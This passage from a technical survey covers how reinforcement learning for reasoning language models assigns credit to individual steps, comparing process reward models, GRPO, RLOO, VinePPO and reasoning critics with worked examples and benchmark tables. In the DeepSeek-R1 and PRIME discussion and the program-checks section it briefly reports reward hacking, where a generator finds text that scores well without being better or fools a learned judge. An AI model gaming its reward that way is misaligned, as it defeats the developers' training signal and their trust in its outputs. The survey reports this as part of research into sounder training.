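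Scoring a response by its lowest step score can also turn a process score into an outcome score. In four public models, including two trained with implicit process rewards, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

### Errors that later steps repair

PRM800K's labels end at the first error, so they contain almost no examples of recovery. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model recovery explicitly. After each step, the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. Their model, RSP, predicts two probabilities for step t. The break probability α_t is the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and the repair probability β_t is the chance that it fixes an existing error. The probability that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

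p_t = p_(t−1) · (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) · β_t, with p_0 = 1.

This p_t is the step's score. If humans have labeled the steps, training fits each p_t to its label. If only the final result is known, training fits the last p_t to that result, and the formula passes the training signal back to the earlier steps.

Suppose a solution to 17 × 24 splits the product, writes 17 × 4 = 64, then corrects the 64 to 68. RSP gives the three steps break probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and the third a repair probability of 0.8. The steps score 0.95, 0.10 and 0.81. The break and repair probabilities fit the correct final answer well, so training changes them little.

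If the repair probability is fixed at zero, the final score is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.09, and the correct answer can be explained only if "64" was not much of an error. The push to lower the second step's break probability is over fifty times as strong as it was with repair, according to the gradient formula that Gan and colleagues derive.

RSP is Qwen3-4B trained further on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. The table compares it with a model trained only on the same step labels, OVM's outcome-trained value model, and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data. The beam search used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, kept four prefixes and tried eight continuations of each.

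| Scoring model | Beam search on MATH500 | Best-of-N, six generators | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 59.8% | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| OVM | 75.2% | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.0% | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| RSP | 78.6% | 74.4% | 65.4% |

The first row suggests that human step labels are a poor guide to search. The same generator scores 65.8% on MATH500 with a single response, so guidance seems to have lowered its accuracy, although the sampling settings may differ. A fifth of PRM800K is a small training set, but OVM did far better without any step labels. Search depends on identifying promising prefixes, and outcome labels provide that information more directly.

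In reinforcement learning, RSP beat training on final answers alone, which reached 63.0%, but its entire lead came from one of six benchmarks, AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. RSP was slightly behind on the other five combined.

Repair accounts for only part of the improvement. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered average beam search accuracy by 3.3 points, while stopping the outcome signal from reaching earlier steps lowered it by 6.7. To check the repair scores, Gan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge about 10,000 pairs of steps. RSP's repair scores were generally higher where Qwen3-32B found a repair.

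### Step labels against outcome labels

In a 2026 comparison on ProcessBench, Nikulkov reports an average F1 of 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels. The best outcome-only model with 8 billion parameters, his own TCRM, scored 44.9. He notes that the step-labelled model had much richer supervision. The two also differ in size, base model and training data, so the 33-point gap does not isolate the effect of step labels. Results from the Qwen team and from Gan and colleagues help separate these factors.

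| Model | Parameters | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | Steps, where rollouts and judge agree | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | Steps, where rollouts and judge agree | 73.5 |
| RSP | 4 billion | Human step labels and outcomes | 65.8 |
| RSP, steps only | 4 billion | Human step labels | 58.3 |
| RSP, outcomes only | 4 billion | Outcomes | 56.2 |
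| TCRM | 8 billion | Outcomes | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM | 72 billion | Complete responses | 38.9 |

Model size matters less than one might expect, since the smaller Qwen process model scores only 4.8 points below the larger one. The base model and data seem to matter more. When Gan and colleagues trained the same base model on only step labels or only outcome labels, the results differed by just 2.1 points. A judging model had already improved their outcome data, though, by filtering out many solutions whose answer and reasoning disagreed.

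ProcessBench also favours models that score whether a step is sound. A perfect value function would be marked down for giving a low score to a correct step that the generator can't build on, or a high score to an error that the generator usually corrects. The poor benchmark results of outcome-only models therefore don't show that they predict outcomes badly.

A model that is much better at detecting errors can be only slightly better at choosing correct solutions. Of the two 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, the process model leads the outcome model by 39 points on ProcessBench, which tests error detection. It led by only 0.4 points, 69.3% to 68.9%, when each model chose the best of eight complete solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator. In another test by the Qwen team, with a different generator, the process model reached 66.6% by choosing the best of eight candidates at every step,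 while the outcome model reached 66.5% by choosing among eight finished solutions. The team suggests that value models may suit search better, because the most clearly correct next step is not necessarily the one that leads to the answer.

### The cost of labels

PRM800K took more than a million human labels before quality checks, and few developers can repeat that for every new subject. Rollouts replace the human labelling with computation, but a ten-step solution with eight completions per step needs 80 completions. *Athena* (2025) needs less data because it has a weak and a strong model complete the solution from each step, then keeps only the steps on which their labels agree. This removes wrong steps that only the strong model can recover from, as well as correct steps that only the strong model can finish from. Wrong steps that both models recover from are still labelled correct.

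Using a model as a judge is the cheapest way to label steps directly for soundness, and a model trained on those labels can find errors better than the judge does. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the Qwen study, scores 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find errors, while the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered labels scores 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 as a judge without any training on step labels, so a developer who can afford to run a strong reasoning model on every solution may not need a process reward model to find errors.

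### Where does a step end?

Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line, and the Qwen team split solutions at blank lines. Neither convention works well for the long output of recent reasoning models, which may try an approach, abandon it and return to it pages later. The first error may be in an attempt that the answer doesn't use. RSP's repair probability accounts for abandoned errors, but someone must still decide where each step ends. That decision also affects the score, because splitting one long step into three usually lowers the product of the step scores.

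Steps have clearer boundaries when an agent uses tools. In *ToolComp* (2025), a step consists of a thought, the choice of a tool and the input to that tool, and annotators mark each part separately. When they reject a step, they must correct it, and the model continues from the corrected version. But annotators count a step as correct if it is a reasonable action towards the final answer, so the label again mixes whether the step is sound with whether it is likely to lead to the right answer.

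### When steps have no right answer

Benchmarks for step errors now extend beyond mathematics. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes one, MR-Ben, that also covers logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. Many statements in these fields are plainly true or false, but the correctness of a search query or a plan is harder to judge.

*PRO-Step* (2026) shows how much this depends on the kind of step. It trains a process reward model for question answering with document search, using labels from a judging model. The research team checked 50 runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate check against a stronger model, agreement was nearly perfect on steps that gave an answer (κ = 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), moderate on searches (0.52), and barely better than chance on reasoning steps (0.12), which the judge had to assess for "new useful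 information". Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but they would make up nearly all the steps in an essay or a piece of advice.

When the final result can be checked, rollouts can label steps without anyone judging whether each step is correct. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps this way for software tests that expose bugs. Human reviewers changed 46 of 450 labels, about 10%. They corrected existing labels instead of writing their own, so they may have let some doubtful ones stand.

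*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned step scores with checks by a program. Each operation declares the types of input it accepts and the type of output it returns, and the program confirms that every step matches them. These checks need no annotators, and a generator can't get past them with persuasive text, as it might with a learned judge. However, they can be exhaustive only about structure, so a search query in the right format can pass even if it searches for the wrong thing.

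## Sampling values, or using the final result alone

Most of the methods so far train a model to score unfinished text, and the quality of its scores limits how good a generator trained on them can be. Many developers now train reasoning models without a learned scoring model. Some give every token in a response the same credit, computed from the final result. Others keep separate credit for each step but estimate the values by sampling completions during training.

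### One credit for the whole response

The reward usually arrives only when a response is complete. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that training should therefore treat the whole response as one action. They favour RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples G responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the average of the others:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1).

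Every token in response i gets the credit A_i. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a close relative called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a version of PPO without the critic. GRPO compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = ( R_i − mean(R) ) / std(R).

Suppose the generator answers a problem four times and gets it right once.

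| Response | Reward | RLOO credit for each token | GRPO credit for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter generator's critic at 112 GB, including what the optimiser stores.

They also point out that GRPO's average includes the response's own reward, which biases the update. This bias alone matters little, because R_i minus the full average is (G − 1)/G times the RLOO credit, so every update shrinks by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. The standard deviation is 0.24 on a problem that the generator solves once in 16 attempts and 0.5 on a problem it solves half the time, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much on the harder problem.

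A group gives no training signal when all its responses succeed or all fail, because every credit is then zero. A generator that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of eight. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this by collecting responses with nonzero credit in a buffer and updating the generator only when the buffer fills. Larger groups also help, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often runs with far more responses per prompt than PPO does.

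### Why equal credit is right on average

Equal credit gives a correct opening the same penalty as a later error, but the opening also gets credit in responses that succeed. Suppose a generator that has written "17 × 24 = 340 + " continues correctly with "68" nine times in ten and wrongly with "64" the other time. With a baseline of 0.9, the opening gets +0.1 in each of the nine correct responses and −0.9 in the wrong one, which adds up to zero.

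This holds for any token. Its average credit under RLOO is V(sa) − b, where b is the expected reward for the prompt. Since b is the same for every token the generator might have written, it drops out of the average update, just as RED's prefix scores do. Equal credit therefore pushes the generator in the right direction on average, although individual updates are noisy.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this noise is tolerable because a pretrained generator puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position. In their tests on chat and summarisation data, a plain policy gradient beat PPO's win rates by 3.2% to 20.3%. But Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. In one software engineering set-up that he cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a run of that length fails, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets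 the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it, and it takes many more runs for the penalties on the correct actions to cancel out.

### DeepSeek-R1's case against process rewards

The best-known model trained with equal credit is DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose rewards came only from fixed rules. A program checked the final answer or ran the code, and another rule checked the format. Trained using GRPO with 16 responses per question, R1-Zero improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%.

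The DeepSeek team chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps. In large training runs, the team had observed reward hacking, where the generator found text that scored well without being better. Retraining the reward model would also have taken considerable computation and complicated the training. The team had tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and that they concluded a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking.

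The low agreement on reasoning steps in *PRO-Step* fits the difficulty of judging them. Reward hacking can also affect reward models that score complete responses. The team used such models to train R1 for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked hacking. PRIME makes retraining easier by updating its reward model on results that the program checks anyway, though the generator can still exploit the model between updates. R1-Zero's results show that strong reasoning doesn't require process rewards, but not how the same generator would have done with good ones.

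These objections apply to scores used as rewards. When a critic's prediction is only subtracted from the final reward, its errors don't change the average update, and the generator gains nothing by fooling it. The DeepSeek team objects to critics because they require memory and computation, and because predicting the final reward is difficult. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so they think a partial response helps little in predicting that reward. A value still has meaning in this case, but if an opening helps little in predicting the result, even its exact value will be close to the average for the prompt, which GRPO already estimates without a critic.

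### How much PPO should rely on its critic

When PPO's λ is 1, the critic serves only as a baseline. At lower values, PPO relies on the critic more, and the critic's errors can change the average update.

Three groups got better results when they raised λ to rely less on the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on HH-RLHF with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. The DeepSeek team compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. PPO did much worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly as well at λ = 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and settled on 1.

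Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critics are inaccurate and that separate credit for each token would be worthwhile with better values. One could also conclude that separate credit isn't worth the trouble.

### VinePPO: values from fresh completions

VinePPO replaces the critic with rollouts. For each problem in a training batch, it does the following:

1. It samples eight responses and splits each into steps.
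2. It feeds the text up to the start of each step back to the generator, samples nine completions and averages their rewards. The average is the estimated value of that prefix.
3. It gives every token in a step the same advantage, which is the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the value after it.
4. It updates the generator on the original responses with PPO, and uses the extra completions for nothing else.

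The estimates are unbiased even with a single completion per prefix, and more completions reduce their noise.

In one of the paper's examples, the generator has to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. In its second step, it proposes calculating f(4), but it needs the x for which f(x) = 4. That step gets an advantage of −0.6, and every other step gets 0. GRPO would have penalised all five steps equally. In another example, the generator writes two lines while combining (4 + 3c)/7 and 2 into one fraction. The lines get advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although both are routine and correct. With nine completions per prefix, sampling error alone can produce differences of about this size.

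### Testing PPO's critic

To test the critic directly, Kazemnejad and colleagues took partial solutions to MATH problems that DeepSeekMath 7B had written during training, sampled 256 completions from each reasoning step, and treated the success rate as the true value. The standard error of this rate is at most 0.03.

A prediction counted as correct if it came within 0.05 of the true value. The accuracy of PPO's critic started low and gradually reached 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. VinePPO averages nine results, so its estimate is always a multiple of 1/9. For a prefix worth exactly 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both count as wrong. VinePPO's high score therefore probably comes mostly from prefixes that almost always succeed or almost always fail, where the measure suits it best.

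The critic often gave high values to prefixes that nearly always failed and low values to prefixes that nearly always succeeded. VinePPO's errors had no such bias. They were largest for prefixes with a value of about 0.5 and disappeared near 0 and 1.

The critic's errors also grew as a solution went on, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the openings of solutions resemble the critic's training text, so it can partly rely on memorization, whereas later steps vary more. For VinePPO, later steps are easier to value because less of the solution remains undecided.

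Finally, they tested whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic scored the step with the highest true value highest. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did hardly better. Near-ties may explain some of these failures, since most steps barely change the chance of success, but they are unlikely to explain most of them, because VinePPO identified the best step with high accuracy in the same test.

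A developer could easily miss all this, because the usual check on a critic is explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for. In these runs it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well on explained variance, as on a correlation pooled across prompts, by recognising which problems are hard, and still be unable to compare two continuations of the same solution.

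### What VinePPO gained and what it cost

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods without reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. At the same training accuracy, it also had higher test accuracy than the other methods. Accuracy rose as the number of completions per prefix increased from one to three to nine.

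The extra completions make each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

| Generator | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The larger model's figures are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, the average step times imply that time fell by a factor of about 1.9, so the reported factor of 3.0 may reflect steps that took less time than average.

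VinePPO differs from the PPO baseline in both its value estimates and its formula for the advantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to more accurate values, on the grounds that everything else stayed the same. Their PPO ran at λ = 1, so a token's credit was R − V̂(s), where R is the final result and V̂ is the critic's estimate. VinePPO uses V̂(next prefix) − V̂(s), which replaces the single final result with an average of nine sampled results. If a step leaves the chance of success at 0.5, PPO would credit it with +0.5 or −0.5 even with a perfect critic, depending on how the response ended. VinePPO's credit would have a standard deviation of 0.24 around the true advantage of zero. PPO at λ = 1 also never uses its critic to compare next steps, so the critic's poor ranking of them can't directly explain why PPO did worse. A run with R − V̂(s) and sampled values would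 separate the two changes, but the paper doesn't include one.

Responses in these experiments were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the method needs much more computation as they grow. If a response has n equal steps, completing it K times from each step generates about K × n/2 times as much text as the response itself. With nine completions per step, that is 45 times as much text for ten steps and 900 times for two hundred.

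A program can restart plain text from any point by feeding the preceding text back to the generator, but Zhang points out that this doesn't restore a web page or files that an agent has changed. He also cites evidence that feeding back a prefix adds some noise even for plain text, because it doesn't recreate the exact internal state of the original run.

### Could a critic be too shallow for the job?

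Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, agree that ordinary critics work poorly but want to keep using learned values. They think the problem is partly that a critic computes its prediction in a single forward pass, meaning the prefix goes through the network's layers once.

Their argument uses two classes of problem from complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, even if each step has to wait for the one before. TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. Most theorists believe that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. The argument then runs as follows:

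1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass.
2. Feng and Zhong (2024) constructed decision processes in which computing the value function is as hard as any problem in P.
3. If P is larger than TC⁰, no such transformer can compute those values in one pass, even if its layers are made wider.
4. A transformer that writes out intermediate reasoning can solve any problem in P, provided it may write enough, because each new token allows another pass that builds on the earlier ones.

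For example, suppose a half-finished solution still needs a hundred calculations, each using the result of the one before, and the answer depends on all of them. The generator gets at least one pass for every token it writes while doing them, but the critic has to predict the outcome in a single pass.

This shows that some value functions are too hard for a critic to compute, but those of real mathematics problems may be easier. Feng and Zhong's result also concerns exact values for the best possible policy, whereas a critic needs only a reasonable estimate for the generator it is judging. A short piece of reasoning might not be enough for the hard cases either, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice.

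### Critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

If the argument applies in practice, making an ordinary critic larger should help little. To test this, Shan and colleagues trained critics ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one generator, Qwen3-8B-Base, which they froze so that every critic had the same target. After tuning the learning rate and the amount of data, they trained each size ten times with different random seeds. They tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, using 16 completions per prefix to estimate each prefix's true value.

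The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and their errors varied widely between seeds at every size. Critics that wrote out their reasoning first had lower errors at every size, became more accurate with size, and varied much less between seeds.

The result fits the complexity argument but doesn't prove that shallow computation is the cause. A critic that reasons in text also keeps the output format it learned in pretraining, while an ordinary critic has to learn a new output layer from scratch, which could make the ordinary critic less stable regardless of depth. Nikulkov's TCRM models also score in a single pass, and their accuracy halfway through a response improved with size, although they were predicting preferences between responses rather than the results of long calculations.

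### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues' method, GenAC (generative actor-critic), splits each response at full stops and line breaks into segments of about 120 tokens. For each prefix, the critic receives the problem, the partial solution, the generator's size and the generator's recent average success rate. It is instructed to judge how hard the problem is, infer the generator's ability from the text, look for progress or errors, and estimate the chance of success. It writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get the predicted value v.

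The critic first learns the format from examples by GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

1 − (R − v)²,

where R is 1 if the response succeeded and 0 if it failed. An answer without a readable number gets 0. By the same squared-error argument as for RAD, the best prediction is the true value. After this pretraining, the critic and the generator train together.

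GPT-5 estimated values poorly, so its examples teach the critic only a format and a sensible length. The table gives the mean squared error of each model's predictions, with and without the information about the generator.

| Model | With information | Without information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same after GPT-5's examples | 0.137 | 0.164 |
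| The same after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5's typical error, the square root of these figures, is about 0.40 without the information and 0.36 with it, which is large for a probability. GPT-5 can solve far harder problems than the generator, but being able to finish a solution isn't enough to predict how often an 8-billion-parameter model will finish it. The critic learns this through reinforcement learning, which trains it on how the generator's responses ended.

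Even the trained critic is imprecise. On held-out problems from its training dataset, its squared error was 0.053, against 0.067 for an ordinary critic. These correspond to typical errors of 0.23 and 0.26. Noise in the 16-completion estimates can account for at most 0.016 of either squared error. The gap between the two critics was wider on unfamiliar problems. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the squared error was 0.025 for the trained critic and 0.052 for the ordinary one.

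Shan and colleagues also tested how well the critics rank options. They generated candidate next segments, estimated each one's true value from 32 completions, and checked how often each critic picked the best one.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

With eight candidates, the reasoning critic still misses the best one two times in three. A perfect critic would miss some too, because 32 completions aren't always enough to identify the best of several close candidates. The ordinary critic, which was pretrained against a frozen generator, does better here than the one in the VinePPO test, which had to learn during PPO from a generator that kept changing.

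### Did better values improve training?

Shan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with each of four methods. One was VC-PPO, which Yufeng Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025. VC-PPO uses an ordinary critic but pretrains it before the generator starts to change, and trains it on the final reward without relying on the critic's own later predictions. The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 responses per problem.

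| Benchmark | GRPO | RLOO | VC-PPO | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.5% | 24.8% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 69.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| MATH500 | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.9% | 21.3% | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.9% | 53.9% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Minerva Math | 42.1% | 43.2% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| Average | 50.2% | 49.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |

The reasoning critic had the best average, but nearly all of its lead came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It made no difference on MATH500 and trailed GRPO on AIME 2025. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a four-point lead there amounts to little more than one problem.

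The GenAC result also comes from a single run. Shan and colleagues ran GRPO and VC-PPO three times each, averaging 50.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for VC-PPO. GenAC leads VC-PPO's average by about one point, while VC-PPO's own runs ranged from 50.4% to 51.2%. Shan and colleagues describe GRPO and VC-PPO as performing similarly, but all three VC-PPO runs beat all three GRPO runs. An ordinary critic with good pretraining may therefore provide about half of GenAC's improvement over GRPO.

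GenAC takes about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO, and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. Including pretraining, the total is 4.5 times GRPO's. Shan and colleagues trained each method for the same number of steps, so their comparison doesn't show what GRPO could have done with the same computation as GenAC. They estimate that using fewer, longer segments, with 10 scores for a 4,000-token response instead of 33, would reduce GenAC's computation per iteration to 2.4 times GRPO's, but they didn't train that version. They also estimate that VinePPO takes 4.3 times as much computation as PPO with four completions per prefix, and didn't train it for comparison either.

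GenAC also runs at λ = 1, so the critic's prediction is only a baseline, as it was when Nikulkov used TCRM as a critic. In one of the paper's examples, the critic scores a correct prefix at 0.6, then drops the score to 0.1 after the generator wrongly dismisses a valid solution. If the response fails, the mistaken step gets a credit of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 before normalisation, but so does any correct step taken from a prefix scored at 0.6. The steps after the mistake get only −0.1. The update doesn't use the drop in score as the credit for the mistaken step, so GenAC's benefit has to come from less noisy updates rather than from its better ranking of next steps.

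### What would settle the dispute

In both studies, an ordinary critic was bad at identifying the best of several next steps, even when it predicted overall success reasonably well. Their results also suggest that more accurate values can improve training. Neither study establishes whether the improvement comes from crediting the right steps or only from reducing noise, which GRPO could also do by sampling more responses.

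An experiment could separate these by combining three sources of values (an ordinary pretrained critic, a reasoning critic and sampled completions) with two formulas for the advantage. One formula would be the final reward minus the value before the step, and the other would be the value after the step minus the value before it. GRPO would use groups large enough to match the other methods' computation. Each version would need at least five runs, since the differences so far are about as large as the variation between runs. The generator should write responses of ten thousand tokens or more.

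If credit for individual steps matters, the second formula should do better than the first with accurate values and worse with values from the ordinary critic. If accurate values help equally under both formulas, they are mainly reducing noise. If GRPO with larger groups does just as well, developers can get the same benefit without estimating prefix values.

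## Whether to predict the average result or the best reachable one

Studies of critics usually define a prefix's true value as the success rate of completions sampled from it, which is an average over everything the generator might write next. But when a search samples many completions and keeps only the best one, the others don't affect its result. Even a perfectly accurate value function can therefore lead such a search to favour the wrong prefix.

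### Two prefixes

Suppose a grader gives each finished response a reward between 0 and 1. Prefix A is an ambitious opening. The generator completes it well one time in ten, for a reward of 1.0, and otherwise gets 0.2. Prefix B is a safe opening that always leads to a reward of 0.5.

| What the score describes | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness so far, if neither contains an error | sound | sound | neither |
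| Average final reward | 0.28 | 0.50 | B |
| Soft value, β = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.50 | A |
| Expected best of 4 completions | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
| Expected best of 5 completions | 0.53 | 0.50 | A |
| Best reachable reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |

With β = 0.2, the soft value of A, β log E[exp(R/β) | s], is 0.2 × log(0.1e⁵ + 0.9e¹) = 0.57. The soft value approaches the average reward as β grows and the best reachable reward as β shrinks. In this example, B's soft value overtakes A's once β exceeds about 0.25.

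The expected best of n completions from A is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ, because all n miss with probability 0.9ⁿ. It first exceeds 0.5 at n = 5.

The example depends on graded rewards. If the reward is always 1 or 0 and a prefix succeeds with probability p, the average is p, the expected best of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the soft value is β log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)). All three rise with p, so they rank prefixes in the same order. If a search for a checkable answer picks one prefix and samples from it, it can therefore rank by the average and make the same choice as it would with either of the other two. Only the best reachable reward ranks prefixes differently, because it is 1 for every prefix that can succeed.

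### FaRMA: scoring by the best continuation

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for predicting the best reachable reward. They argue that controlled decoding and their own earlier method, PARGS, can prefer prefixes that don't lead to the best response. In the example of prefixes A and B, only A can lead to a reward of 1.0, but both methods prefer B. Controlled decoding learns the average rewards, 0.28 for A and 0.5 for B. PARGS learns how often responses that start with one prefix beat responses that start with the other. If annotators always prefer the higher reward, A wins 10% of the time, so PARGS scores A about 2.2 points below B (log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2).

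Their alternative, FaRMA, has a loss with two parts. The first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. The second ties each prefix to its best extension:

( r(s) − max r(sa) )², with the maximum over all next tokens a.

FaRMA's maximum passes the highest scores back towards the prompt, whereas TCRM's smoothness term passes back average ones. In FaRMA, the last prefix before the end gets the score of its best ending, the prefix before that gets the highest of those scores, and so on back to the prompt. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, a prefix's score equals that of the best complete response that begins with it. A decoder that always chose the highest-scoring token would then produce the best response.

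FaRMA is also fast, because one call to the reward model scores all possible next tokens. For a 128-token response, FaRMA makes 128 calls, while a method that scores ten candidates separately for each token makes 1,280. Rashid and colleagues report that FaRMA generates text much faster than other guided methods, with quality competitive with those methods and with retraining the generator, although CARDS scored higher on dialogue. The speed comes from the shape of the output layer, which could also predict averages, so the results are stronger evidence for the architecture than for using the maximum as a target.

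### When the best continuation is out of reach

An ordinary generator may almost never produce the continuation that earns the best reachable reward. If A reached 1.0 once in a thousand attempts instead of once in ten, its best reachable reward would still be 1.0, but a search that samples from A would need 470 completions before A became the better choice.

The maximum reward over all possible continuations is nearly the same for most prefixes, because almost any bad opening can be followed by an admission that it was wrong and then a perfect answer. In the 17 × 24 example, the prefixes ending in "68" and "64" both have a best reachable reward of 1.

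In FaRMA's defence, guidance can make rare continuations common if the scores are accurate. If A's success depends on a single token with probability 0.1, a decoder that considers ten candidates will probably include that token and can choose it. The same applies to three such choices in a row, which plain sampling would get right once in a thousand attempts. But taking a maximum makes accurate scores harder to achieve. For most prefixes in a preference dataset, the data contain only one next token, so the scores of the tens of thousands of others rest on generalisation. The maximum picks out whichever of them has the most inflated score. If 32,000 equally good tokens had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.4 too high.

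Setlur and colleagues faced the same problem in 2024 when choosing whose progress a step score should measure. They propose a separate "prover" policy, because adding the generator's own advantages to the outcome reward leaves the direction of the update unchanged. One kind of prover samples K solutions and keeps the best. If a step raises the generator's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2, it raises this prover's chance from about 0.34 to 0.59 when K is 4 and the samples are independent.

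| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Best of 4 | 0.344 | 0.590 | 0.246 |
| Best of 64 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

If the prover gets a moderate number of attempts, K, the step's effect on its success is easy to see, but a large K hides the effect because the prover succeeds with or without the step. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, provers with K above 1 but not too large likewise improved the generator most. With unlimited attempts, a prover would measure the best reachable reward, and the measured progress would disappear.

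### One completion or a collection

The average result is the best score to use when a search returns a single completion. Hariri and colleagues point out that when a search instead collects completions and chooses among them later, how much another completion helps depends on the ones already collected.

Suppose the best response found so far is worth 0.5. Another completion from B adds nothing, while one from A has a 10% chance of adding 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.05. If the best response so far is worth only 0.2, B adds 0.3 and A adds 0.08 on average. A is the better choice when the best response so far is worth more than about 0.44, even if the search can sample only one more completion. Fixed scores for A and B can't capture this change in ranking because they don't depend on the best response so far.

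How the search makes its final choice also matters. A reliable checker can pick out one correct answer among fifty completions. In a vote, a correct answer that 10% of the completions give will lose if the rest agree on one wrong answer, but will usually win if the rest are spread evenly over twenty different wrong answers. A prefix's chance of success is not enough to tell these cases apart.

A deduction from the reward for each completion can determine when to stop searching. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) treats search as a Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with uncertain prizes and keeps only the best prize. Each prefix gets an index, the reward in hand at which the expected gain from one more completion equals the deduction. If the deduction is 0.02, the index is 0.8 for A and 0.48 for B, so the search should try A first and stop once it finds a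 reward above 0.8. If the deduction is 0.06, the indices are 0.40 and 0.44, so the search should try B first.

### Predicting the best of many

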